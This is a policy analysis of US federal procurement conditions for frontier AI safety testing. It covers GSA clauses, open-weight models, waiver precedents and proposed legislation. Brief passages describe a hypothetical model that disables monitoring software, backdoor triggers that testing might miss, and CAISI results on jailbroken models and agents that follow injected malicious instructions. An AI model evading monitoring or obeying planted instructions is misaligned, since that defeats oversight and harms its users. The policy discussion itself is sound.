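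The usual remedy is mandatory flowdown. The agency's contract requires the integrator to include a term in its agreement with the cloud company, which must include the same term in its agreement with the developer. This fails if one company leaves the term out, or if the developer refuses to reopen a signed agreement. Crowell & Moring suggested that contractors check whether their agreements with AI suppliers allow flowdown or need renegotiating. A large cloud company could probably get a frontier developer to accept new terms, but a small integrator that buys access on the developer's standard terms could not.

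A contractor can also ask its supplier for an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier complies. Attestations are easy to collect, but the contractor usually has no way to check them. If the statement listed each test and its date, the government could at least compare it with the supplier's records.

A developer can face government requirements without signing a government contract, even if no clause requires contractors to pass those requirements on. Contractors have a reason to do so anyway, because they can be liable when a supplier's failure makes their own certifications false. According to Tillipman, this leads them to write incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data into subcontracts, reseller agreements and the terms for connecting software to a model.

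This pressure works only if the contractor has certified something about the developer's conduct. A reseller that promises only to protect the agency's data has little reason to ask how the developer tested the model. And because fraud liability requires knowledge, a reseller that honestly relied on a developer's false attestation would probably not be liable. The reseller may therefore be safest collecting signed attestations and asking few questions, as long as it does not ignore obvious warnings.

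### How GSA's clause changed its reach

GSA changed its approach to suppliers in each version of its AI clause. The March 2026 draft made the contractor responsible for any "service provider" that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system. According to Pullin and colleagues, the term included companies that were not subcontractors.

The June draft replaced that single category with four roles:

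- the developer, which designs or trains the model or makes it available
- the system operator, which hosts and runs it
- the system integrator, which adapts it for a particular use
- the service provider, which delivers the finished product to the government

Each role had its own flowdown clause, so contractors had to work out which role or roles each supplier played. The draft also barred contractors from transferring government data to any company without the proper flowdown terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier that refused the terms therefore could not handle the agency's files.

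Companies at both ends of the supply chain objected. Nvidia, which supports open-weight models, argued that a developer that publishes a model may never receive government data and so could not carry out duties to protect that data. Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its products, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform provider could answer for models it does not control. Microsoft also had concerns about its role in supplying open and third-party models, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

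The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, made Palantir's point more generally. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control. An integrator, for example, cannot guarantee that a model is neutral or stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content.

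Developers object that they never see the data, and integrators object that they do not control the model. Each objection is reasonable for the duties it concerns, but if GSA exempted both groups on these grounds, no company would be responsible for how the model was tested.

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position, quoted by Will, that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The October clause drops the four roles and covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and also "processes, transmits, or handles" government data. A company that developed the model but never processes, transmits or handles the data does not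 meet this definition.

The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors when choosing and overseeing them. It must also show its compliance through flowdown terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of its vetting. An integrator could use this process to ask about safety tests, but the clause does not require that, and the integrator need not vet a developer that falls outside the definition.

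### Why a data trigger can miss the developer

In the benefits agency's purchase, the developer's duties depend on where the model runs. If the cloud company forwards each request to the developer's servers, the developer processes claimants' files, and the clause should flow down to it. If the cloud company runs its own copy of the model and the developer never sees the requests, the clause apparently doesn't cover the developer. The agency gets the same model with the same weaknesses in both cases.

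Suppose that three months after the sale, the developer discovers in its own laboratory that the model sometimes disables monitoring software. If the clause does not cover the developer, GSA's terms do not require it to tell anyone. The cloud company and the integrator would not know about the problem, so they could not report it. Even if they knew, the contractor's duty to give notice of weakened guardrails might not apply, because it concerns changes to the model and the model has not changed.

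Handling an agency's data is a sensible trigger for duties about data, because a company that never receives the agency's files cannot leak, delete or train on them. But who handles the files has no bearing on whether the developer checked the model for dangerous capabilities before release. A safety condition therefore needs a different trigger, such as having trained the model that the agency uses.

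According to Tillipman, the Department of Energy's neutrality clause flows down to subcontractors at all tiers, so a company's duties do not depend on whether it handles government data. The table applies each approach to a developer whose model runs entirely on a cloud company's servers.

| Clause | How it selects suppliers | Does it reach this developer? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA, March 2026 draft | Any company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI | Indirectly, because the contractor answers for it |
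| GSA, June 2026 draft | By role | Yes, through the developer's flowdown clause |
| GSA, October 2026 clause | By contact with government data | Apparently not |
| Energy Department | Subcontractors at all tiers | Probably, if the developer counts as a subcontractor |

The last answer is uncertain because the developer may have licensed its model to the cloud company for general sale, long before the agency wanted it. The developer could argue that it is an ordinary commercial supplier, not a subcontractor on this project. Every agreement in the chain must also include the clause. An agency that copied the clause for safety testing would reach more developers than GSA's clause does, but would still depend on companies with little interest in enforcing the term.

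### Shorter routes to the developer

An agency could avoid most of these problems by applying the condition to the model. The contract would let the integrator supply only versions on a CAISI list of tested models. The integrator and the contracting officer would then not have to rely on an attestation from a company two contracts away.

A list works less well for continuing duties. CAISI can record that a test took place, but only the developer can report a theft of its weights or an incident in its laboratory. To cover these duties, the developer could sign one agreement with CAISI or GSA that applied to every federal use of its models, however the agency bought them. Agencies would then buy only models whose developers had signed. The developer would have to report directly to the government, so a reseller would not have to pass on the developer's confidential information about a security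 flaw.

The integrator would still have duties of its own. It chooses the instructions, tools and filters around the model, and these can make a tested model more dangerous. A model that only summarises files can do less damage than the same model with permission to change payment records. The contract should require the integrator to test the finished tool and report incidents involving it, since those are matters the integrator controls.

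### When an agency downloads the model

An open-weight model can reach an agency without a supplier. An employee can download the weights and install them on the agency's servers, and the developer may never find out. The developer has not promised the agency any tests or incident reports. If it later discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a warning or a new version, but it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

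Running a model this way also has safety advantages. The agency can keep sensitive files on an isolated network and can itself switch the model off. The model stays the same until the agency changes it, so a vendor's updates don't make earlier test results out of date.

More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Google and OpenAI, defended open-weight models in a July 2026 letter. According to Will, they wrote that closed models are not inherently safe because they too can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argued that open models help users avoid depending on one provider. Many of the signatories sell or build on open models, but their point about outside inspection is sound, because independent researchers can study a downloaded model in ways that would require the developer's permission if the model were closed.

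The same features make safeguards harder to maintain. A user who controls the weights can remove filters and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For an agency, the greater risk is that its staff will install a version someone else has altered, rather than that they will do this themselves on purpose.

### GSA's three kinds of "open"

Nvidia warned that the June draft's duties for developers would shut open models out of government contracts. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that do not host services.

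The October clause distinguishes three kinds of openness:

- A **fully open model** has its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for public inspection, including the data used to train and test it.
- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An **open-LLM component** is a part of a language model system that is open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and redistribute.

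Contractors do not have to pass down the terms on foreign origin, ownership and control for fully open models or open-LLM components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. GSA's distinction makes sense for foreign control. If a foreign company trained a model to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase, researchers with the training data and code would be more likely to discover this than researchers with only the weights.

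The new definition of a subcontractor probably helps open-weight developers more than these categories do. A developer that only posts its weights online never handles government data, so the clause should not flow down to it. A company that hosts the model for an agency handles that data, and would be subject to the foreign-control terms if the model were only open-weight.

None of the three labels indicates how safe a model is. A developer could publish all of a model's code and training data without testing whether the model helps people make weapons. GSA's clause eases the terms for such a model because outsiders can inspect it, even if no one has. The clause does not apply if an agency's staff download a model without a contract.

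### Letting the government test a model once for everyone

CAISI could test the most widely used open-weight models and share the results with all agencies. As Tillipman notes, the government can assess any model "whether or not its developer volunteers".

CAISI has already done this with Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models whose weights anyone can download. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the evaluation. CAISI also tested agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

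These results would help an agency choose a model to read outside emails or documents, where an attacker could hide such instructions. Congress has separately barred the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's AI, but buyers can also use tests to assess models that no law bans.

The tests cannot show how the developer trained the model, what data it used or whether it checked for dangerous capabilities before release. They could also miss a phrase that triggers hidden behavior unless the testers happened to use it. CAISI can ask a cooperative developer for training records and earlier test results, but if the developer is unwilling, CAISI has only the model and whatever the company has published.

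A test also does not cover later fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. The benefits agency might fine-tune a model on old claims to improve its summaries, and unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. CAISI should therefore publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files it tested that changes if anyone alters them. An agency could use the fingerprint to check that its copy matched the tested version, and would need at least a short new test after fine-tuning.

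CAISI has completed about 24 evaluations a year, so testing ten open-weight models a year at the same depth would use around two fifths of its current capacity. A shorter test aimed at agencies' needs would use less.

White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change as the technology advances, according to a New York Times report cited by Will. If a testing condition also applied only to closed models, integrators could avoid the delay by switching to an open model that the government had not examined.

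These tests would also normally come after release, when criminals and foreign governments could already have the weights. They would protect agencies from choosing a bad model, but would not stop the developer from publishing it.

### Making the host responsible

If a company hosts an open-weight model for an agency, the contract can give that company the duties it can carry out. The company can test the version it runs, watch for misuse, report incidents within 72 hours and take the model out of service. It can also promise to install corrected versions when the developer publishes them.

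This partly answers Palantir's objection. A host cannot truthfully certify how another company trained a model, and the contract should not require it to. But the host chose the model and is paid to run it, so it is reasonable to expect the host to know how the model performs on standard tests. If a host cannot learn enough about a model to offer it for sensitive work, it can choose another.

Smaller hosts may struggle with the cost, and several companies could pay for the same tests on the same model. Hosts would also have a reason to test lightly, since a bad result could lose them a sale. Both problems would be smaller if CAISI tested the model itself and the host tested only what it had added or changed.

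When the agency runs the model on its own servers, the agency is the host, so an internal rule would have to give a named official the same duties, including reporting incidents to CAISI. Many agencies lack staff who could do the testing, so this would work best for models that CAISI had already assessed.

### Allowing only listed models

The strictest option is to forbid agencies from using any open-weight model that is not on an approved list. Like any rule that restricts the buyer, this would cover free downloads as well as purchases.

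Each entry on the list should give the model's name, the fingerprint of the approved files, the uses that CAISI considers acceptable and the date of the last test. A model might be suitable for drafting letters on an isolated computer but not for running as an agent with access to email. An open-weight developer may have no interest in federal business, so an agency that wanted a model could nominate it for the list, and CAISI could give priority to models that several agencies had requested.

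The drawback would be slower access to new models and fewer chances for staff to experiment. An exception for researchers working on isolated machines with no sensitive data would reduce these problems with little risk. It would also let CAISI's testers download a model on the day of its release.

A list would also give the government a substitute for the developer's power to withdraw a product. If researchers found a dangerous flaw, CAISI could remove the model from the list and tell agencies to shut down their copies. For that to work, agencies would have to record which models they run and where, including versions their staff have fine-tuned.

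## How often have waivers and revisions weakened conditions on contractors?

Where agencies have published figures, waivers have usually excused a small share of purchases. Some conditions on contractors have weakened much more because officials rewrote them or did not check compliance. Nobody appears to have measured this across all federal conditions, so the evidence comes from a handful of well-documented cases. They show three ways in which a condition can weaken:

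- **Case-by-case waiver.** The rule stays in force, but an official excuses a particular purchase, company or agency.
- **Revision.** Officials soften or withdraw the rule for everyone, as the Pentagon did when it suspended outside CMMC assessments and GSA did between drafts of its AI clause.
- **Non-enforcement.** The text stays the same, but nobody checks compliance or acts on violations.

### The ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment

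Section 889 of the 2019 defence act bars agencies from buying telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. It also bars them from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as an important part of its systems, even for work unrelated to the government. Companies must make a reasonable inquiry and declare whether they use it. A contractor that later finds such equipment has one business day to report it, according to Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022).

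Congress allowed two kinds of waiver. The head of an agency could excuse a company once, for up to two years, given a compelling justification and a plan to phase out the equipment. That power ended in August 2021 for purchases of the equipment and in August 2022 for contracts with companies that use it. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can still grant waivers in the interest of national security. These waivers need no phase-out plan, as the federal claims judge Silfen (2025) noted in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States*.

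There appears to be no public total of section 889 waivers, but two of the director's waivers differ greatly in length. The director granted the Defense Department a waiver for low-risk goods, such as food and clothing, until September 30, 2020, then extended it by two years, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Pentagon grants contractors two-year extension on Huawei ban*. That waiver lapsed in 2022. The foreign aid agency USAID's waiver runs through 2028 and covers work in countries such as Egypt, where no phone company complies with the ban.

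Compliance inside agencies looks fairly good. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) reports that four of six agencies found no banned equipment on their networks, while the Energy Department found one possible device. The Defense Department found three, though its scan covered only the edge of its network. In 2019 it had found more than 300 networked video devices from the five companies. The ban may not explain the whole decline, because in 2021 the department could not agree on what to do about the devices, and cameras wear out anyway. Sellers can also hide a product's origin, as when one American company colluded with a banned manufacturer to sell rebranded surveillance equipment to the Treasury. GAO examined equipment held by agencies, so its findings are weak evidence of what contractors use in their own offices.

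### Buy American waivers

Since 1933 the Buy American Act has generally required agencies to buy American-made goods. An agency can waive it if no adequate domestic product is available, the domestic product costs too much, or buying it would be against the public interest. OMB's Made in America Office has reviewed most proposed waivers since 2021. Agencies must also normally publish waiver requests for 15 days of comment, so a manufacturer can point out that it makes the product.

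GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2023) found that 17 agencies had reported 745 proposed or final waivers by June 2023. In 86% of these, the agency said no domestic supplier could provide what it wanted to buy. More than half of the 745 were for laboratory equipment and supplies. The Department of Homeland Security took 1,051 contract actions under non-availability waivers in fiscal 2025, according to department figures reposted by G2Xchange. These actions were worth $80.2 million, or 1.87% of the department's spending subject to the act.

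The public record leaves out some waivers. The Defense Logistics Agency used 15 in 2022 without central review or public comment, and the government's website could not accept one of the seven types of waiver, the one used when domestic products cost too much. In September 2025 OMB officials told GAO that they planned no further action on either problem. An earlier GAO audit found that officials had recorded waivers or exceptions incorrectly in 6 of 38 contracts.

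Blanket waivers matter more than these gaps because one can cover more purchases than hundreds of individual waivers. The defence secretary waives the act for 28 partner countries under trade agreements, according to GAO's *International Trade* (2024). Most of the agreements are decades old and renew automatically, and the Defense Department has done little to monitor their effects on American industry.

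Agencies also break the rule without a waiver. According to FEDweek's *Audit Sheds Light on Lack of DoD Compliance with ‘Buy American’ Requirements*, an inspector general found that Defense Department staff had not ensured compliance in $35 million of lighting projects, partly because they relied on the main contractors to certify what subcontractors had installed. An agency that accepted a reseller's word about a developer's safety tests would make the same mistake.

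### Cloud services without authorisation

When OMB made FedRAMP compulsory in 2011, it exempted only private clouds that a single organisation ran entirely inside federal facilities. But in a 2019 GAO survey, 15 of 24 large agencies said they did not always use the programme. One had 90 unauthorised services, and the other 14 had 157 between them. Officials at two agencies said they could not find an authorised provider that met their unique needs, according to Nextgov's *Audit* (2019).

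By the end of 2022, nine of 23 agencies still reported using unauthorised services, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). But agencies' use of the programme had grown from 390 authorisations in 2017 to 1,478 in April 2023. Some of that growth reflects wider use of cloud computing, but it suggests that a poorly enforced condition can still change what agencies buy.

GAO partly blamed OMB for not monitoring compliance. GAO had recommended better monitoring in 2019, but OMB and GSA did not set up a process until September 2023, almost 12 years after the original memo. Checks after authorisation have also been patchy. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that four agencies fully monitored only three of the eight cloud systems it examined.

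### The secure-software attestation

The closest precedent for a safety attestation is a form in which software vendors stated that they followed secure development practices from a NIST guide. Vendors assessed their own compliance. The form resulted from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2021, after hackers entered federal networks through SolarWinds software.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
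| May 2021 | Biden orders stronger security for software that agencies buy |
| September 2022 | OMB tells agencies to collect attestations from vendors |
| March 2024 | The White House approves a standard form |
| January 2025 | Biden directs officials to write the process into the FAR |
| June 2025 | President Trump withdraws that direction |
| January 2026 | OMB rescinds the requirement |

Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in industry took the withdrawal of the FAR plan as a sign that the administration disliked the attestation. OMB ended the requirement seven months later. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored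 insecure hardware.

Some of the companies covered by the rule did not find it very burdensome. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote on behalf of the industry group SAFECode that almost any company with a mature security programme would meet the underlying NIST standard. The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expected the new approach to create more uncertainty for vendors, because each agency may now keep the form, write its own requirements or ask for nothing.

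There appear to be no public figures on how many vendors complied or how many waivers OMB granted. Vought was therefore right that the form was unproven, but OMB rescinded it less than two years after the White House approved it. OMB could do so with a four-paragraph memo because officials had never added the requirement to the FAR. A safety attestation required only by an OMB memo would be just as easy to cancel.

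### Waivers in the government's AI rules

Waivers of OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI are quick because an agency's own chief AI officer grants them, but that officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. The Director of National Intelligence has less reason to be lenient in granting waivers of section 889, since most of the purchases are for other agencies.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers of the DeepSeek ban in section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act for research, training, evaluation or certain national security work, such as counterterrorism. The research exception is sensible, because officials cannot study a foreign model without running it. GovWin IQ also lists "mission-critical functions" as grounds for a waiver, which an official could interpret broadly. The Defense Department does not appear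 to have published a count of these waivers, and the ban is less than a year old.

Section 1061 of the same act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the technology and the expected duration. But as Basumallik and colleagues point out, the department does not have to send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

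### What the lasting conditions had in common

| Condition | Legal basis | Who can excuse compliance | Known exceptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Statute | Director of National Intelligence | No public total; one waiver runs through 2028 | Long waivers where no alternative exists |
| Buy American | Statute | Agencies, usually after OMB review | 745 reported by June 2023, plus 28 partner countries | Blanket waivers and weak checks |
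| FedRAMP | OMB memo, then statute | Narrow exemption for private clouds | 247 unauthorised services in 2019 | Non-enforcement |
| Software attestation | OMB memo | OMB | No public count | Revision |
| High-impact AI safeguards | OMB memo | Each agency's chief AI officer | No total available | The buyer can excuse itself |
| Section 1532 | Statute | Defence secretary | No public count | Too early to tell |

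The conditions that Congress wrote into law are all still in force, whereas OMB cancelled the software attestation and the 2024 red-teaming term by memo. This does not prove that statutes make conditions last, because Congress might legislate only when a condition already has broad support. Statutes also protect a rule's text better than its enforcement, as the lighting projects show.

End dates seem to limit how long waivers last. The Pentagon's section 889 waiver lapsed on a fixed date after one extension, while the automatic renewals for partner countries have continued for decades. A senior official outside the buying agency can stop routine requests but may still approve a very long waiver, as happened with USAID.

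Public notice of a waiver helps when someone has a reason to object. American manufacturers want the sales that a Buy American waiver would send abroad, and they have political support. In May 2026 Trump promised to end "Waiver Loopholes", according to the Miami Herald (2026). The FAR rewrite kept the central review and public posting of non-availability waivers, according to OPM, the government's personnel office. No comparable group of companies stood to lose sales if OMB dropped the software attestation.

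Reports to Congress have been slow to produce change. The FedRAMP audits went to congressional committees, and OMB eventually began collecting quarterly figures from agencies. It is too early to tell whether faster notice under Section 1061 discourages waivers.

### Waivers when every agency wants the newest model

Section 889 has worked best where agencies could buy from other suppliers. In Egypt they had no alternative, so a waiver lasted for years. Agencies buying frontier AI may often be in the same position, because only a few developers make the leading models. If a new, untested model is much better than its rivals at finding software flaws, an agency can truthfully say that no tested model meets its needs. The same argument could support using the compelling-need exception to debarment.

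Frequent releases make the problem worse. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days, and CAISI needs 120 days to test each one, including time in the queue. If an agency gets a 120-day waiver for each new model and switches to it on release day, its staff will always be using an untested model, even though every waiver ends on schedule. Officials therefore need to limit the agency's total time on untested models as well as the length of each waiver.

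A waiver rule for a testing condition could borrow the best features of the earlier ones:

*An agency may use an untested frontier model only if:*

1. *the head of the agency states in writing why no tested model can do the work;*
2. *a named official outside the agency approves;*
3. *the agency publishes the request for 15 days, unless the need is urgent or classified;*
4. *the waiver covers one use and ends after 90 days;*
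5. *the agency relies on such waivers for that use for no more than 180 days in any year;*
6. *the agency notifies Congress within 30 days, and again if it renews the waiver.*

The third term would let a rival developer reply that its tested model could do the work. Rivals would have a commercial reason to check, as American manufacturers do under Buy American. The drawback is a 15-day delay, which is a quarter of the time before the developer in the example releases its next model.

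These terms would not ensure that the condition is enforced. To do that, each agency could publish a quarterly list of the frontier models it uses, which outsiders could compare with CAISI's list of tested models. Agencies should start publishing these lists when the condition takes effect, so that OMB does not go another decade without reliable figures.

### How far the precedents carry over

The section 889 and Buy American rules depend mainly on who made a product or where it was made, which rarely changes after purchase. A safety test applies to one version of a model, so a testing condition would produce many more waiver requests per product. But the leading developers might release only about 30 models a year, and Congress and the press could examine waivers for those models much more closely than they could examine 745 requests for laboratory equipment and other goods.

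The stakes also differ, because a mistaken Buy American waiver may lose a domestic manufacturer a sale, while a mistaken safety waiver could put a dangerous model on a government network. FedRAMP is a better guide to that risk because it also requires a technical assessment before use. The software attestation is the best guide to how a president or OMB might treat a safety attestation, but it ended too soon to show whether vendors would have told the truth.

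### The case for allowing waivers

Some waivers let agencies do work that would otherwise be impossible. Justice Department agents use banned phones in countries where no others work on the local networks. Under the waiver, the department keeps the phones off its own networks and tells agents not to discuss sensitive operations on them. An agency that needed an untested model for urgent cyberdefence could take similar precautions, such as running it on an isolated system.

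A waiver can also be too hard to get. Devex's *Section 889 US Chinese telecoms clause causing chaos for NGOs* reported an adviser's estimate that the ban had cost aid groups millions of dollars. A representative of the sector called the available waivers limited and complex. GSA disqualified one company from a large contract because it used Egyptian networks under USAID's waiver, but Silfen ruled that GSA had misread the law. A waiver for an AI model should therefore state whether other agencies must accept it.

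Banning waivers would probably lead some agencies to break the rule quietly, as many did with FedRAMP. A waiver at least records who approved the exception and why. Agencies would need fewer waivers if they could use a model provisionally for low-risk work while CAISI finished its tests.

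## How do contract conditions compare with direct regulation?

A contract condition binds only developers that want federal agencies to use their models, while direct regulation can bind any developer that trains or releases a frontier model, whoever its customers are. This wider reach is the main argument for a statute. The main argument for contract conditions is that agencies can impose them now, whereas Congress has not yet required any developer to test a frontier model.

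### The proposals for direct regulation

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also write CAISI into law and, for three years, give it $100 million a year and override state AI laws, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. ARI, the group behind the May letter on federal contracts, objected that states could no longer go further than the federal rules.

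On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills expire if they do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

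The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with a developer's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report when it deploys a new model, and reports serious incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
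- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending also retain a licensed verifier, which judges whether their safeguards are adequate.

The bill would require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not require. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court.

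Sexton, who wrote Third Way's plan for mandatory vetting, sees a large gap in both texts because neither requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The FRONTIER Act also relies on a new Commerce Department official to write three sets of rules within 180 days, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill does to set up that official's office.

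The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would control releases more tightly. A developer could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even as open source, unless the developer took part in Energy Department testing. It would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes no pass mark, so a developer could apparently comply and still release a model with alarming test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

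In its own blueprint, published on June 2, 2026, OpenAI asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a model's release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission.

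| Proposal | Check before release | Power to stop a model | What a contract cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published risk report | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Suspend a model that a developer uses only internally |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department testing | Deployment is illegal for developers that do not take part | Forbid the public release of open weights |
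| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI evaluation | None | Require tests from developers with only private customers |
| Third Way plan | Vetting by CAISI or licensed private verifiers | A failed model cannot be released | Keep a failed model from private customers |

The OpenAI blueprint also includes a contract condition. Agencies would stop using unevaluated frontier models on government systems and not buy products that rely on them for sensitive work. Anthropic's June framework goes further than the OpenAI blueprint on releases in general. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

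### Strengths and weaknesses of each route

| | Contract conditions | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models agencies use | Every developer above the law's threshold |
| Speed | Weeks or months by executive action | Time to pass a law, then time to write rules |
| Legal durability | A later president can cancel them; company-wide terms may fail in court | Lasts until Congress changes it, though officials may not enforce it |
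| Sanctions | Lost payments and contracts; fraud suits | Fines, suspended models and, in some cases, prosecution |
| Transparency | Developers' reports often go only to the agency | The law can require public reports and written reasons |
| Expertise | Each buyer needs it, unless CAISI does the testing | One office or a few licensed verifiers can build it |
| Political misuse | Officials can drop a supplier they dislike | Officials can stop a developer's sales to everyone |

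Khan makes the best short case for contracts, calling procurement a tool that the government "fully controls and needs no new authority to use". This claim is roughly right for tests of the model an agency is buying, but too optimistic for conditions on a developer's other models. Just Security argues that a president would need an existing statutory power or a new law to impose general licensing lawfully. Contracts would therefore be legally safer for a president who wanted binding tests within a few months.

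Regulation can be slow even after Congress passes a statute. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. Khan also notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

Sexton argues for a statute by comparing AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the government vets before they reach the public. An AI developer could avoid contract conditions by not selling to the government, while drug companies must run safety trials whoever their customers are. The comparison is strongest for dangers to the public, which an agency's refusal to buy a model does little to reduce. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising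 proposal so far because it would let licensed verifiers change their methods as models change, instead of fixing technical standards in law.

A statute can still miss some developers. A company that spent $2 billion on frontier models but had no revenue would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. It would not have to publish a framework, though the secretary could suspend its models.

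The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory "choke point" will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. This is a serious objection to a release veto, because an official who abused the veto could shut down a developer's whole business. But a statute can limit the official's power, as the FRONTIER Act does with expiry dates and court review. Using contracts instead does not avoid the problem, since Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work had no end date.

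### When would a developer refuse the business?

Public-sector sales make up about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them. It would have a financial reason to give them up if meeting a safety condition cost more than losing the sales.

A contract condition that delayed each new model by a month could cost a developer about as much as losing its public-sector revenue. At the pace of the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $2.7 billion a month. If each new model raised revenue by 3%, releasing it a month late would cost about $80 million. Six such delays a year would cost about $490 million, close to the $500 million in yearly public-sector revenue that the company said it could lose. The 3% is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out profit margins and customers who might switch to a rival during the wait. Still, it suggests that a developer could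 credibly refuse a condition that regularly delayed its commercial releases.

A test that fits into the existing schedule is far less burdensome, and developers have accepted such tests voluntarily. Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Within days of the June 2026 order on voluntary testing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, according to Lawfare. A developer's threat to leave the federal market over a similar contract term would therefore be hard to believe.

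Developers do refuse terms they find unacceptable, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Lau and Frame, 2026, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's decision to fight its exclusion in court suggests that federal sales, or the private sales that depend on them, matter more to it than the 1.5% figure implies. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, so a developer that refuses terms also has to expect a rival to take its place.

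A threat to refuse the contract conditions is most credible from a developer with little federal business and few customers among government contractors. A company that only publishes open weights may lose nothing by refusing.

Fines do not always put more pressure on a company than the threat of losing contracts. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, is less than the public-sector revenue Anthropic said was at risk. However, a court could set a higher fine, and most companies would not openly break the law for a year. The fine for breaking a FRONTIER Act emergency order could be as high as $10 million a day, or $500 million over 50 days.

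### Has the government already created a licensing system?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The department acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The models returned on July 1, but Sexton notes that the administration never explained what had made them safe enough.

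Export law was an awkward basis for this. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the rules a "strained fit", partly because the department had said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. In May 2025 the department had rescinded a rule that would have created a control category specifically for model weights.

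Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

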